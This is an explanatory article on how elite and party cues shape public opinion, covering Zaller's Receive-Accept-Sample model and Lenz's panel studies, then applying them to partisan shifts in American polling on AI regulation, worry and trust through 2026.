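# Elite cues and public opinion on AI

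## How could leaders shape what people tell pollsters?

In the study of public opinion, *elites* are people whose public statements on politics reach many others, including politicians, officials, experts, journalists, activists and, on artificial intelligence (AI), the heads of AI companies. An *elite cue* is a signal of where a known leader or group stands on an issue, and people can adopt that position without weighing the arguments. A cue from a political party or its leader is a *party cue*. Political scientists have long argued that Americans take many of their policy opinions from such cues. The best-known account of how this happens is the Receive-Accept-Sample (RAS) model, which political scientist John Zaller set out in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In this model, people receive political messages, accept some of them as reasons for taking a side, and answer survey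 questions from whichever of those reasons come to mind.

Most people have thought little about how governments should regulate AI, yet they answer when a pollster asks. The same thing happens on older, more familiar issues. When the National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of American voters, asked about President George W. Bush's tax cuts, interviewers let people say they hadn't thought about the matter. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) reports that 53 percent of the less informed and 24 percent of the highly informed gave no opinion. Far fewer people declined to answer questions where interviewers did not offer that option. Some ordinary poll answers must therefore come from people who would say they hadn't really thought about the subject if they were given the chance.

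### Answers from the top of the head

A *panel survey* questions the same people more than once, so that researchers can see when they change their minds. In one, interviewers asked Americans in January and June 1980 whether the United States should try to get along with Russia and whether the government should cut its services. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that only about half gave the same answer both times, when about 30 percent could have done so by chance. Question order also affects answers. In a well-known Cold War experiment, 37 percent of respondents would let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73 percent when interviewers first asked about letting American reporters into Russia.

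Zaller and Feldman's explanation is that most people hold a mix of *considerations* on each issue, meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other, rather than a ready-made opinion. People usually have some considerations on each side. To test this, they used a 1987 survey in which interviewers asked people policy questions and what went through their minds, in two interviews a month apart. One respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government services in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention the schools.

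Such mixed feelings were common. When interviewers made people stop and think before answering, roughly three quarters showed some conflict or ambivalence on each of three issues. When interviewers instead asked people after they had answered what had come to mind, between 36 and 48 percent did. These figures are rough because coders had to use their judgement to categorise people's remarks, and they disagreed on 10 to 15 percent of cases.

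### The four axioms

Zaller's book adds an account of how considerations get into people's heads in the first place. It needs two more terms. *Political awareness* is how much a person follows and understands politics, which researchers usually measure with factual questions. A *predisposition* is a stable leaning, such as party loyalty or values, that makes a person accept some messages and reject others. Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reproduces Zaller's four axioms. In plainer words they are:

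- **Reception.** The more a person engages with an issue, the more likely that person is to come across political messages about it and understand them.
- **Resistance.** People tend to resist arguments that clash with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.
- **Accessibility.** The more recently a person has thought about a consideration, the more quickly it comes to mind.
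- **Response.** People answer survey questions by averaging across the considerations that come to mind at that moment.

The resistance axiom helps explain how leaders can shape opinion. Someone who hears that a bill would eliminate jobs, and doesn't know who is making the argument, may have no idea whether a loyal Democrat or a loyal Republican is supposed to agree. A cue supplies that knowledge. Zaller describes an experiment by James Kuklinski and Norman Hurley in which black respondents rated their agreement with a statement that African Americans should stop making excuses and rely more on themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with the same statement was 2.57 when the speaker was anonymous, 2.97 when it was attributed to George H. W. Bush, and 4.11 when it was attributed to Jesse Jackson.

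Two short formulas capture most of the model. The first covers changes of mind. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, treats opinion change as two steps, reception of a message and then acceptance or rejection of it, so the probabilities multiply:

P(change of mind) = P(receive) × P(accept, given receipt)

The second covers the survey answer itself. Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, gives it as:

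P(liberal answer) = L / (L + C)

Here L and C are the numbers of liberal and conservative considerations available in a person's mind. Someone with three liberal considerations and two conservative ones gives the liberal answer 60 percent of the time. This assumes that the person answers from a single consideration drawn at random, which suits a hurried respondent. Someone who averages over several draws is more likely to give the more numerous side's answer, so with three independent draws the 60 percent becomes about 65.

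Each message a person accepts adds to L or C, which links the two formulas. If the same person accepts two more conservative considerations, the chance of a liberal answer drops from 60 percent to 43 percent. This can happen without a moment of conversion, and the person may not notice any change.

An invented example shows how political awareness and party loyalty interact. Suppose a president publicly opposes new rules on AI, and the message reaches 20% of people with low awareness, 60% of those with middle awareness and 95% of those with high awareness. Among the president's supporters who receive it, 90% accept it, whatever their awareness. Opponents with low awareness accept it at the same rate because they don't connect it with a politician they dislike, but opponents who follow politics closely mostly reject it.

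| Awareness | Receives the message | Opponents who accept it | Opponents who change | Supporters who accept it | Supporters who change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| High | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Among the president's opponents, those with moderate political awareness change their opinions most. They follow politics closely enough to hear the president's message but not closely enough to resist it. Supporters don't resist the message, so those who follow politics more closely change their opinions more.

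If the leaders of both parties oppose the rules, nobody has a partisan reason to resist the message. The president's opponents accept it at the same rate as supporters, and the attentive members of both parties move together, well ahead of everyone else. When the leaders disagree, the attentive members split by party. In the table, supporters and opponents of the president move equally at low awareness, but differ by 0.18 at middle awareness and by about 0.7 at the highest level. A widening gap between supporters of opposing parties on an issue is called *polarization*. In practice the gap would be even wider, because the other party's leaders would send their own message.

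### Vietnam and the budget deficit

American opinion on the Vietnam War followed both patterns in turn. In 1964 Congress authorized President Lyndon Johnson to use military force in Vietnam, by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate and unanimously in the House. While leaders agreed, more politically aware people were more likely to support the war, whether they were liberal or conservative. As leaders came to disagree, the most aware liberals and conservatives diverged in their views.

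From 1964 to 1966, moderately aware liberals became more favourable to the war while highly aware liberals turned against it. Zaller calls this a crossover and attributes it to a difference in how prominent the pro-war and antiwar messages were. The pro-war message was prominent enough to keep reaching liberals who followed politics only moderately. The antiwar message was new and much less prominent, so it was mainly the most attentive liberals who picked it up.

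This pattern counts against the explanation that liberals and conservatives thought the war through and reached different conclusions because of their different values. That could explain why attentive people on each side drifted apart, but not why moderately aware liberals moved the opposite way from attentive liberals in the same two years. Zaller found similar crossovers in the 1984 Democratic presidential primaries, between Gary Hart and Walter Mondale, and in congressional elections.

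The evidence has gaps. Larry Bartels, another political scientist, objected that Zaller's statistical models of Vietnam and the congressional elections used variables that were not quite right. Zaller agreed, but replied that the crossovers are visible in the raw data. He also inferred the Vietnam cues from what was happening in politics instead of measuring them directly, and says that measuring them would be very valuable. Enns (2007) raises a more basic challenge in a dissertation, *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, which uses attitudes to Vietnam and defence spending to test the hypothesis that opinion changes uniformly across the public. If people at every level of awareness move in parallel, awareness cannot have the effect that the RAS model assumes. The crossovers are the best reply to this challenge, which is another reason to measure the cues.

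The budget deficit is a simpler case. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it a very important problem in December 2007, when Bush was president, but Republicans were more likely to say so in December 2011, when Barack Obama was president. The government was running a deficit in both years, and both times the partisan gap was widest among the most politically aware people, as the RAS model predicts.

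Michael Tesler, who drew up the comparison for Zaller, warns that the two surveys used different answer options and awareness questions. Their percentages are not directly comparable, but the change of direction is clear. Circumstances had also changed. Republicans could say that the deficit was much larger under Obama, and Democrats could say that Bush had inherited a surplus and run up a deficit without the excuse of a recession. But a voter who consistently cared about balanced budgets had reason to worry in both years, and it is hard to see why a change of president should reverse which party worried more.

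The deficit figures come from two separate surveys, so they cannot show that anyone followed a leader, and Zaller concedes that they contain no evidence about the effects of communication. Showing *position adoption*, in which people change their view on an issue to match that of a politician they already support, requires a panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once. Zaller credits Gabriel Lenz with perhaps the strongest evidence of that kind.

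### The Parable of Purple Land

If people get their opinions from leaders, it matters where the leaders get theirs. In a 1992 parable, Zaller imagined a country called Purple Land where taking cues serves citizens well. Experts of different political leanings study each new problem and debate it openly, and citizens follow the experts who share their values. The public therefore agrees when experts of every leaning agree, and splits along the same lines as the experts when values divide them. Either way, citizens end up with roughly the opinions they would have reached with the time and training to study the problem themselves.

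*Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?* (Hochschild, 2012) describes the outlook behind the parable. Zaller presumed that elites and experts usually choose better than a public that knows little about policy and mostly isn't interested in it, and he valued the public chiefly as a check on governments that go astray. Hochschild finds cases for and against following elites. After the US Surgeon General first reported on the harms of smoking in 1964, annual cigarette consumption fell from its 1963 peak of 4,345 per adult to just under 1,700 in 2006. The decline was steepest among the most educated, who would have been the most likely to receive the message. On Vietnam, though, officials and experts insisted for about a decade that losing the South would set off a chain of further losses, and the public followed them into what most Americans now regard as a disaster.

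Purple Land could perhaps withstand some bad expert advice, but Zaller gave it up in 2012 because he had come to think that experts mostly don't set party positions. Abortion was the clearest case, and he writes that "science was the least part of anyone's motivation." Some hospital doctors helped put the issue on the public agenda in the 1950s, but they were Catholics upholding church doctrine. Feminists then won a place in the Democratic Party against resistance from union leaders and some civil rights leaders, and from 1976 onwards they could ensure that the party's presidential nominees supported abortion rights. Religious conservatives did the equivalent in the Republican Party, starting with presidential nominations in the 1980s.

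The 2003 invasion of Iraq came closer to the parable, since the policy began with a group of defence intellectuals who published their ideas and argued for them openly. But Purple Land's experts earn their authority by surviving debate with rival experts. The defence intellectuals kept rival Republican foreign policy experts out of their meetings and, in the account Zaller relies on, did not debate liberal ones.

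Zaller now replaces the parable of Purple Land with an account of parties as coalitions of interest groups and activists. Each group has its own causes, but they agree on a common programme and nominate candidates committed to it, who then send out the cues. The RAS model still applies, because it describes how messages spread, whoever wrote them. But a loyal voter who follows the party is now following the terms of a bargain among activists, rather than the considered judgement of like-minded experts, as in Purple Land. Experts influence those terms only where they have allies inside the coalition. Zaller thinks that climate scientists have such allies among liberal activists, and speculates that energy companies have had more say over the Republican position on global warming.

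### Leaders who guess at what voters will want

Zaller's other correction is that leaders are not entirely free to choose their cues. Politicians try to anticipate *latent opinion*, which polls do not yet show but which could emerge by a later election, because it can cost them their jobs. Zaller takes this idea from the political scientist V. O. Key.

Ordinary polls are a poor guide to what people will think after circumstances change. In 1988, 18 percent of Americans said that the United States should send troops if Saudi Arabia needed protection from Iran. Less than two years later, Iraq invaded Kuwait and threatened Saudi Arabia, and more than 75 percent favoured sending troops. The people polled in 1988 answered honestly, but they could not know what they would think with an invasion in the news. A politician who relied on that poll would have badly underestimated later support for sending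 troops.

Presidents John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson faced a similar problem over Vietnam. Zaller presents evidence that both men expected the American effort there to fail. They also expected Republicans to attack any president who let the country fall to communism, and voters to side with the Republicans. Polls at the time did not show that voters were so committed to Vietnam, but Kennedy acted as if they were. In 1963 he told a friendly journalist that he could not hand "a piece of territory like that" to the Communists and still win re-election. Johnson worried that losing Vietnam might get him impeached. The near-unanimous votes in Congress in 1964 help to explain why attentive Americans of both parties backed the war. Those votes were thus partly a response to what leaders thought voters would punish.

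Something similar happened before the Iraq War. In a Gallup poll of 20–22 September 2002, 37 percent favoured and 58 percent opposed an invasion if the United Nations was against it. Even so, a Democratic strategist told the *Washington Post* that every House Democrat facing a tough re-election race planned to vote for Bush's war resolution, which did not depend on United Nations support. Zaller thinks these Democrats did not trust the polls to hold up under Republican attack. This is plausible but hard to test, because latent opinion by definition does not show up in the polls. Zaller himself says that judging latent opinion from history can also go wrong.

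If he is right, researchers who study real events will tend to overrate the power of cues, because they can observe only the cues that leaders chose to give, and leaders tend to keep quiet when they expect their followers not to follow. For example, the data don't include the antiwar speech that Kennedy never gave. Zaller guesses that it would have won over some highly aware liberals, perhaps enough to produce the polarization that the RAS model predicts but, in Kennedy's view, too few to win the next election.

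## Do voters really adopt their leaders' positions?

Voters may agree with a politician they support because they adopted the politician's opinion, because they chose a politician who already agreed with them, or because both reached the same view separately from shared values. In *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz (2012) tries to work out which came first, the vote or the opinion. He concludes that voters usually pick a politician for other reasons, such as the state of the economy, and then adopt that politician's positions.

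An ordinary poll can't show whether voters adopt their leaders' positions or choose leaders who already share their own. In the 1948 presidential election, for example, Harry Truman opposed a law restricting labour unions, his Republican opponent Thomas Dewey supported it, and Truman won unexpectedly. In a survey that October, about 60 percent of people who thought unions were doing a fine job planned to vote for Truman, compared with less than 30 percent of those who thought the country would be better off without unions. The researchers who ran the survey concluded that Truman had won by reminding voters of economic concerns that favoured the Democrats. But as Lenz points out, the figures would look the same if voters had started with no views about unions, liked Truman because the economy was growing, and then adopted his position on unions.

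### Social Security in 2000

Lenz uses panel surveys that recorded the same people's votes and opinions before and after an issue became prominent. In the 2000 presidential campaign, that issue was Social Security, the federal pension programme. George W. Bush wanted to let workers invest part of their contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters that both surveys interview the same people. Suppose Bush and Gore each have 100 supporters in the summer, and 60 of Bush's and 50 of Gore's favour investing. By November, the figures are 75 and 35. People may have voted on the issue, with 15 Bush supporters who opposed investing switching to Gore and 15 Gore supporters who favoured it switching to Bush. Or everyone may have kept their candidate, while 15 of Bush's supporters came to favour investing and 15 of Gore's came to oppose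 it. Either way, each candidate still has 100 supporters and 110 of the 200 people favour investing, so polling a new sample each time wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. Interviewing the same 200 people twice would show whether the 30 who changed something changed their candidate or their opinion.

*Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz, 2009) found that when an issue gets heavy coverage, some people learn where the candidates or parties stand on it, and then often adopt the position of the side they already preferred. Earlier researchers had thought that such coverage makes people give the issue more weight when they judge politicians, an effect known as priming. Lenz reanalysed four supposed examples of priming, including the Social Security dispute, and found little evidence of it.

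This learning step also counts against the explanation from shared values. If Bush's supporters had worked out for themselves that investing suited their belief in free markets, they would not have needed to learn Bush's position first. It doesn't show that they simply deferred to him, though, because people who learn a candidate's position often hear the candidate's reasons at the same time. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, give the example of the 1976 debates between Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford. Viewers tended to adopt their favoured candidate's position on unemployment insurance, but panel data can't separate Democrats who deferred to Carter from those who found his arguments convincing.

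*The Rational Voter?* (Magazinnik, 2020), a set of lecture slides on the book, reports that voters did hold politicians to account for their performance. When the economy became more prominent, people's approval of the president came into line with their earlier judgements of how the economy was doing. Lenz looked for the same effect on ten policy issues and did not find it. People changed their minds about a politician when they changed their minds about the politician's performance, but not when they changed their minds about a policy.

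A panel that begins shortly before a campaign can still miss people who chose their party for its policies years earlier. In *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a press release from the University of California, Berkeley, Lenz says some voters care deeply about policy but seem to decide how to vote before the campaign starts. His evidence is therefore strongest for voters who had not thought much about an issue until the campaign brought it up.

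### Nuclear power and immigration in Europe

Lenz reports that voters also followed politicians outside the United States, in British, Canadian and Dutch elections. His book also has a chapter on the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Nuclear power is a useful comparison because an accident can change people's opinions without any politician taking a new position.

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the German government turned against nuclear power. Meyer and Schoen (2017), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, found that German voters became more sceptical of nuclear power after the accident, particularly supporters of the governing parties. These supporters should have moved most if voters were following their leaders. But they may also have been more favourable to nuclear power beforehand, which would have left them more room to change their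 minds because of the accident itself.

Meyer and Schoen also argue that the government's reversal could stop it from losing votes but could not win it extra ones. If so, the government was responding to voters at least as much as leading them, much as Kennedy did over Vietnam.

The evidence that voters follow their parties is clearer on immigration. In *Adapting to party lines*, Harteveld and colleagues found that Dutch and Swedish party supporters adjusted their views on immigration towards their party's position. The effect was especially noticeable among supporters of non-mainstream parties.

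### Do the converts mean it?

People may adopt a party's position without caring about it. Zaller points to a finding in Lenz's book that voters who adopted their party's position during a campaign did not then vote on the basis of it. He worries that such voters may just be telling interviewers what a good Democrat or Republican is supposed to think. The evidence comes from only a few cases, each over a short period, and Zaller allows that voters might come to hold these opinions more deeply over time.

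In *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*, an article for the polling company YouGov, Lenz used a survey from the 2012 election to compare people who thought abortion should always be legal with people who thought it should never be. More than 60 percent of the first group said the economy was getting better, but only 9 percent of the second group did. These gaps appeared only among the roughly 60 percent of respondents who knew where the candidates and parties stood on abortion. Views on abortion contain no information about the economy, and different values can't easily explain a disagreement about whether it is improving, so people were most likely giving answers that suited their candidate.

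Poll respondents may not believe the partisan answers they give. Zaller describes two experiments in which researchers asked factual questions about subjects such as the economy and the budget deficit, and paid some people for accurate answers. Payment made the answers more accurate and greatly reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans. When he wrote, nobody had shown that incentives could do the same for opinions about policy, which have no correct answer to reward. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any poll in which the two parties' supporters suddenly disagree, because the gap may accurately reflect what people say but be a poor guide to what they would do.

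### Letters from real legislators

Broockman and Butler tested whether politicians need to give arguments to change voters' minds or only need to state their position. Working with eight Democratic state legislators in the Midwest, they first surveyed voters in each district about four issues on which the legislator's position was likely to be unpopular. The legislators then sent letters on official letterhead to randomly chosen voters, each stating a position the voter had not previously shared. About a week later, interviewers called the voters for what seemed to be an unrelated survey.

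In the first experiment, in 2013, one legislator sent letters to about half of 1,146 voters, and interviewers later reached 395 of the 1,146 again. The recipients were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator than the people who weren't sent a letter, with a margin of error of about six points. Just over half of the recipients remembered getting something from the legislator, so the effect on people who read the letter was probably larger.

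The second experiment, in 2014, involved seven more legislators, 17 issues and more than 1,000 voters. This time everyone got one of three letters. The first took no position on any issue. The second stated a position with almost no justification, for example that a state-run retirement plan would have a positive effect on many residents' lives. The third stated the same position and argued for it at length. For the retirement plan, it described the success of the state's existing pension fund for government workers and the number of Americans with no retirement savings.

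The arguments in the long letter did not make it detectably more persuasive than the short one. On a scale where 0 means disagreeing with the legislator, 0.5 means undecided and 1 means agreeing, the short letter moved people 0.039 toward agreement and the long one 0.022. The long letter's effect was not statistically significant, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. Voters whose letter took a position they opposed also rated the legislator no lower than those whose letter took no position, and the data rule out a drop of more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

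These results support Lenz on the point his panels couldn't settle, since people changed their views even when they got almost no argument. But the effects are small, and the follow-up came too soon to show whether they lasted. Only 20 percent of the comparison group in the second experiment had heard of their legislator, so many recipients were deferring to a little-known official, which is different from adopting the position of a politician they already supported. The long letters also don't prove that arguments are useless, because people may not have read them.

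Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested loyalty to Donald Trump, a much better-known politician, in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements about policy, so they could truthfully tell some people that he supported a liberal position and others that he supported a conservative one. A comparison group got no information about his view. The people most likely to follow Trump in either direction were strong Republicans, those who approved of him, those who called themselves conservatives and those who knew little about politics.

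This is hard to explain by shared values, because conservative values can't lead the same group of people to opposite positions on the same policy. It also shows that people who know little about politics are among the readiest to accept a leader's message when an experiment puts it in front of them. Real campaigns tend to hide this because these people often miss the message.

### When people know more about the policy

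Participants in experiments on party cues usually learn very little about the policy itself. To test what happens when people know more, John Bullock varied both the policy information they received and the positions of party leaders in two experiments, reported in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). The policy information affected people's opinions at least as much as the party cues did, and the cues did not seem to stop people from thinking about the policy.

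That limits Lenz's conclusion without contradicting it. Bullock himself says that people rarely have even a modest amount of information about policies, and the voters in Lenz's panels were often still learning where the candidates stood. In two large experiments, Tappin and McKay (2026, *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*) found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. People may therefore follow party cues more because they lack information than because they don't think hard enough.

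Supporters who know their leader's position can still be persuaded by arguments against it. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand used 48 messages to show 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. They told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. People seemed to treat the leader's view and the argument as separate pieces of information and consider both.

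Here too, people moved towards their leaders, which is consistent with Lenz's main result. But the experiment contradicts a stronger claim that people sometimes draw from results like his, that party loyalty makes arguments pointless. Adding arguments to the letters achieved nothing, but that doesn't necessarily conflict with this experiment, because people at home can throw away a letter after the first paragraph, while people taking a survey have the message put in front of them.

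*The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) gives the strongest reason to doubt that the effect is large. Many earlier experiments used simplified descriptions that made the parties' positions obvious. Skytte used 70 real news articles about political proposals and made a second version of each with the party cues removed. Representative samples totaling 12,177 Americans read the articles and gave their opinions. The cues had mostly modest effects. In real articles, they are often subtle or ambiguous, and they compete with details about the policy.

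Results from simplified experiments therefore probably overstate the effect of a single news story. Skytte's results don't show that Lenz's panels were wrong, because Skytte's readers saw the parties' positions in an article, while a campaign repeats them for months. Some readers may also have already known where the parties stood, so comparing articles with and without the cue would miss any influence the parties had before the experiment.

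### When voters change parties instead

Abortion is the best-known issue on which many Americans did not simply follow their party's leaders. Zaller describes a panel study by Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman covering the 1990s, when the parties' positions on abortion were becoming clear. Well-informed partisans who did not consider the issue important tended to bring their opinions into line with their party's. Among those who did consider it important, some changed their opinion and others changed their party. Less informed people showed no systematic change.

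Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that opinions about abortion were almost as stable as party loyalty in a survey that interviewed the same people in 1982 and 1997. The correlation between people's answers in the two years was 0.59 for abortion and 0.63 for party, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Of 935 people, only nine had no opinion on abortion in 1982, and only twelve had none in 1997.

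Over the same period, the correlation between views on abortion and party rose from 0.07 to 0.22 overall, and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. Achen and Bartels concluded that women, who on average knew and cared more about the issue, were more likely than men to change their party to fit their opinion. Well-informed men followed the same pattern as women, while other men were more likely to change their opinion to fit their party. Achen and Bartels left Catholics out of this analysis because the church sends a strong cue of its own.

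These studies may have found more people changing sides partly because they cover many years, whereas Lenz's campaigns lasted months. But time alone can't explain why people who cared about abortion behaved differently from people who didn't. Party cues are probably strongest when people have only a loose opinion, know little about the policy, and hear clearly and repeatedly where a leader they trust stands. They are probably weak when people already care about the issue, have other information, or don't know where their leaders stand.

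In *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, Tesler (2015) found support for the first of these conditions in earlier research and in five new cases. When an issue got more attention, people with loosely formed opinions tended to change them to fit their existing loyalties and values. People with firmly formed opinions tended to keep them and give them more weight when judging politicians. So something like the priming that Lenz failed to find seems to happen on issues where people's opinions are firmly formed.

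People can also lose trust in their party on a single issue without abandoning the party. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which some people heard where their party stood, along with a suggestion that lobbying by interest groups and campaign donors was the reason. They were significantly less likely to follow the party than people who heard only where it stood.

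## Has American opinion on AI followed party leaders?

If Americans take their opinions on AI from party leaders, those opinions should change after the leaders make their positions known, and in the direction the leaders favour. The clearest signals have come from presidents:

- October 2023: Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government.
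- January 2025: Donald Trump revoked that order on returning to office.
- July 2025: Trump's administration published its AI Action Plan, which favoured fewer regulations.
- December 2025: Trump signed an order directing the government to challenge state AI laws.
- June 2026: Another order set up a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* describes it as a modest increase in oversight that kept the broader deregulatory stance.
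- September 2026: Heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report.
- November 2026: After talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

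Trump has mostly favoured fewer rules, although the June order and the November remarks point the other way. Democratic leaders' position has been less clear. Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that in September 2026 they were stressing the urgency of AI without agreeing on what to do about it.

Polls on AI measure different things: whether people worry about it, whether they want the government to regulate it, whether they trust the government or AI companies to handle it well, and whether they approve of a particular leader's record. A Republican could worry about AI, want more regulation and still approve of what Trump is doing.

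### Worry about AI

Six times since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows only one large change, a rise in the share who were more concerned than excited from 38 percent on 12–18 December 2022 to 52 percent on 31 July–6 August 2023. That share has barely moved since, and was 52 percent again on 22–28 June 2026. The 2021 question also explained what AI programs do, but the wording was the same before and after the rise (Pew Research Center, 2026).

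*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) breaks the answers down by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards. Among Democrats, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in November 2021 to 46 percent in summer 2023 and 51 percent on 9–15 June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025. According to *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (Tech Brew, 2025), the share was about 15 points higher among Republicans than Democrats in both 2021 and 2023. Concern must therefore have risen by similar amounts in both parties between those years.

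Democrats' concern had risen by 15 of its eventual 20 points by early August 2023, almost three months before Biden signed his order and 17 months before Trump returned to office. That timing doesn't fit the idea that Democrats became worried because Trump embraced AI. The decline in Republican concern fits Trump's influence better, since he took office partway through it, but the June 2025 survey came a month before his Action Plan. Pew also asked the question in August 2024, and a party breakdown of those answers could show whether Republican concern had begun to fall before the election.

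In several 2026 polls, Democrats have been more worried about AI than Republicans. The figures below come from four sources. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) is a survey by a group that advocates AI regulation. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports a YouGov poll, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) is from a Democratic-aligned pollster.

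| Answer | Poll | Dates in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth | AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 61% | 52% |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | 18–21 September | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 76% | 54% |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI | Navigator Research | 1–5 October | 46% | 34% |

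The gap ranges from 9 to 24 points depending on the question, so the table can't simply extend Pew's series. Still, the parties were level in June 2025, and the Democrats' lead on all four questions a year later is probably not a coincidence. A partisan gap seems to be opening in the direction you would expect from Trump's enthusiasm for AI.

### Support for regulation

Republicans have not followed Trump on regulation. In Navigator Research's October poll, 61 percent of them wanted more regulation of AI, compared with 74 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of independents. Overall support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025, to 66 percent, and only 12 percent wanted less.

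Other pollsters asked whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that, between 17 February and 20 March 2026, 53 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats said it had. In October, the figures were 68 and 86 percent in a survey of 2,980 people, according to Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026). The surveys used different samples, so the share of Republicans who agreed may not have grown by as much as 15 points, but neither survey suggests that Republicans moved towards Trump. The question also prompts people to judge the current government, which may be why it divided the parties more than Navigator's question did.

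The December 2025 order on state laws gave Republicans a definite position to adopt, which makes it a more specific test. Six months later, the AI Policy Institute found that only 20 percent of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI, compared with 16 percent of all likely voters. Half of voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and 20 percent would let them keep their own rules indefinitely.

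The institute's own results show how much the choice of question can matter. It found that 57 percent wanted to ban a local data center that would face no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent wanted a ban when the alternative was a data center with mandatory safeguards. Still, its question about state laws would have to be very slanted to reduce Republican support from a majority to 20 percent.

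Even Trump's most committed supporters have not adopted his administration's enthusiasm for building AI infrastructure, at least near their own homes. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction*, a survey of 1,000 people published on 14 September 2026, found that the strongest supporters of his MAGA movement opposed a data center in their community by 42 to 25 percent. In Barber and Pope's experiment, people like these followed Trump whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. Opponents of data centers mostly gave local reasons, such as water use and land, so some of them may support his policy if the centers are built elsewhere.

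### Trust in government and companies

Republicans used to trust the US government to regulate AI less than Democrats did, and now they trust it more. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 17–23 February 2026, the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The change had probably happened by 24–30 March 2025, two months into Trump's term, when 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union to do it.

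These answers are poor evidence that anyone adopted a leader's position on AI, because people could give them without having heard Trump say anything about AI. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, much as they worried about the budget deficit mainly when the other party held the presidency.

Trust in AI companies is harder to explain that way, since the companies did not change hands. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In February 2026, 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence.

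Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual reputation ranking of well-known companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X widened too. The Washington Times (2026) links the change to the Trump administration, which promotes AI and has reversed earlier federal oversight. People may have come to see the industry as on Trump's side.

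Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of only 1 point. It had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Perhaps the dispute led Republicans to like Anthropic less than other AI companies, or Democrats to like it more. But many people may not have known about it. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 83 percent of respondents were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and 65 percent were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

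### Approval of leaders' handling of AI

Most polls find that far more people disapprove than approve of Trump's handling of AI. In the AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September, 67 percent disapproved and 31 percent approved. A week later, Navigator Research found that 52 percent disapproved and 33 percent approved. Many more of Navigator's respondents gave neither answer, which probably explains most of the difference in disapproval.

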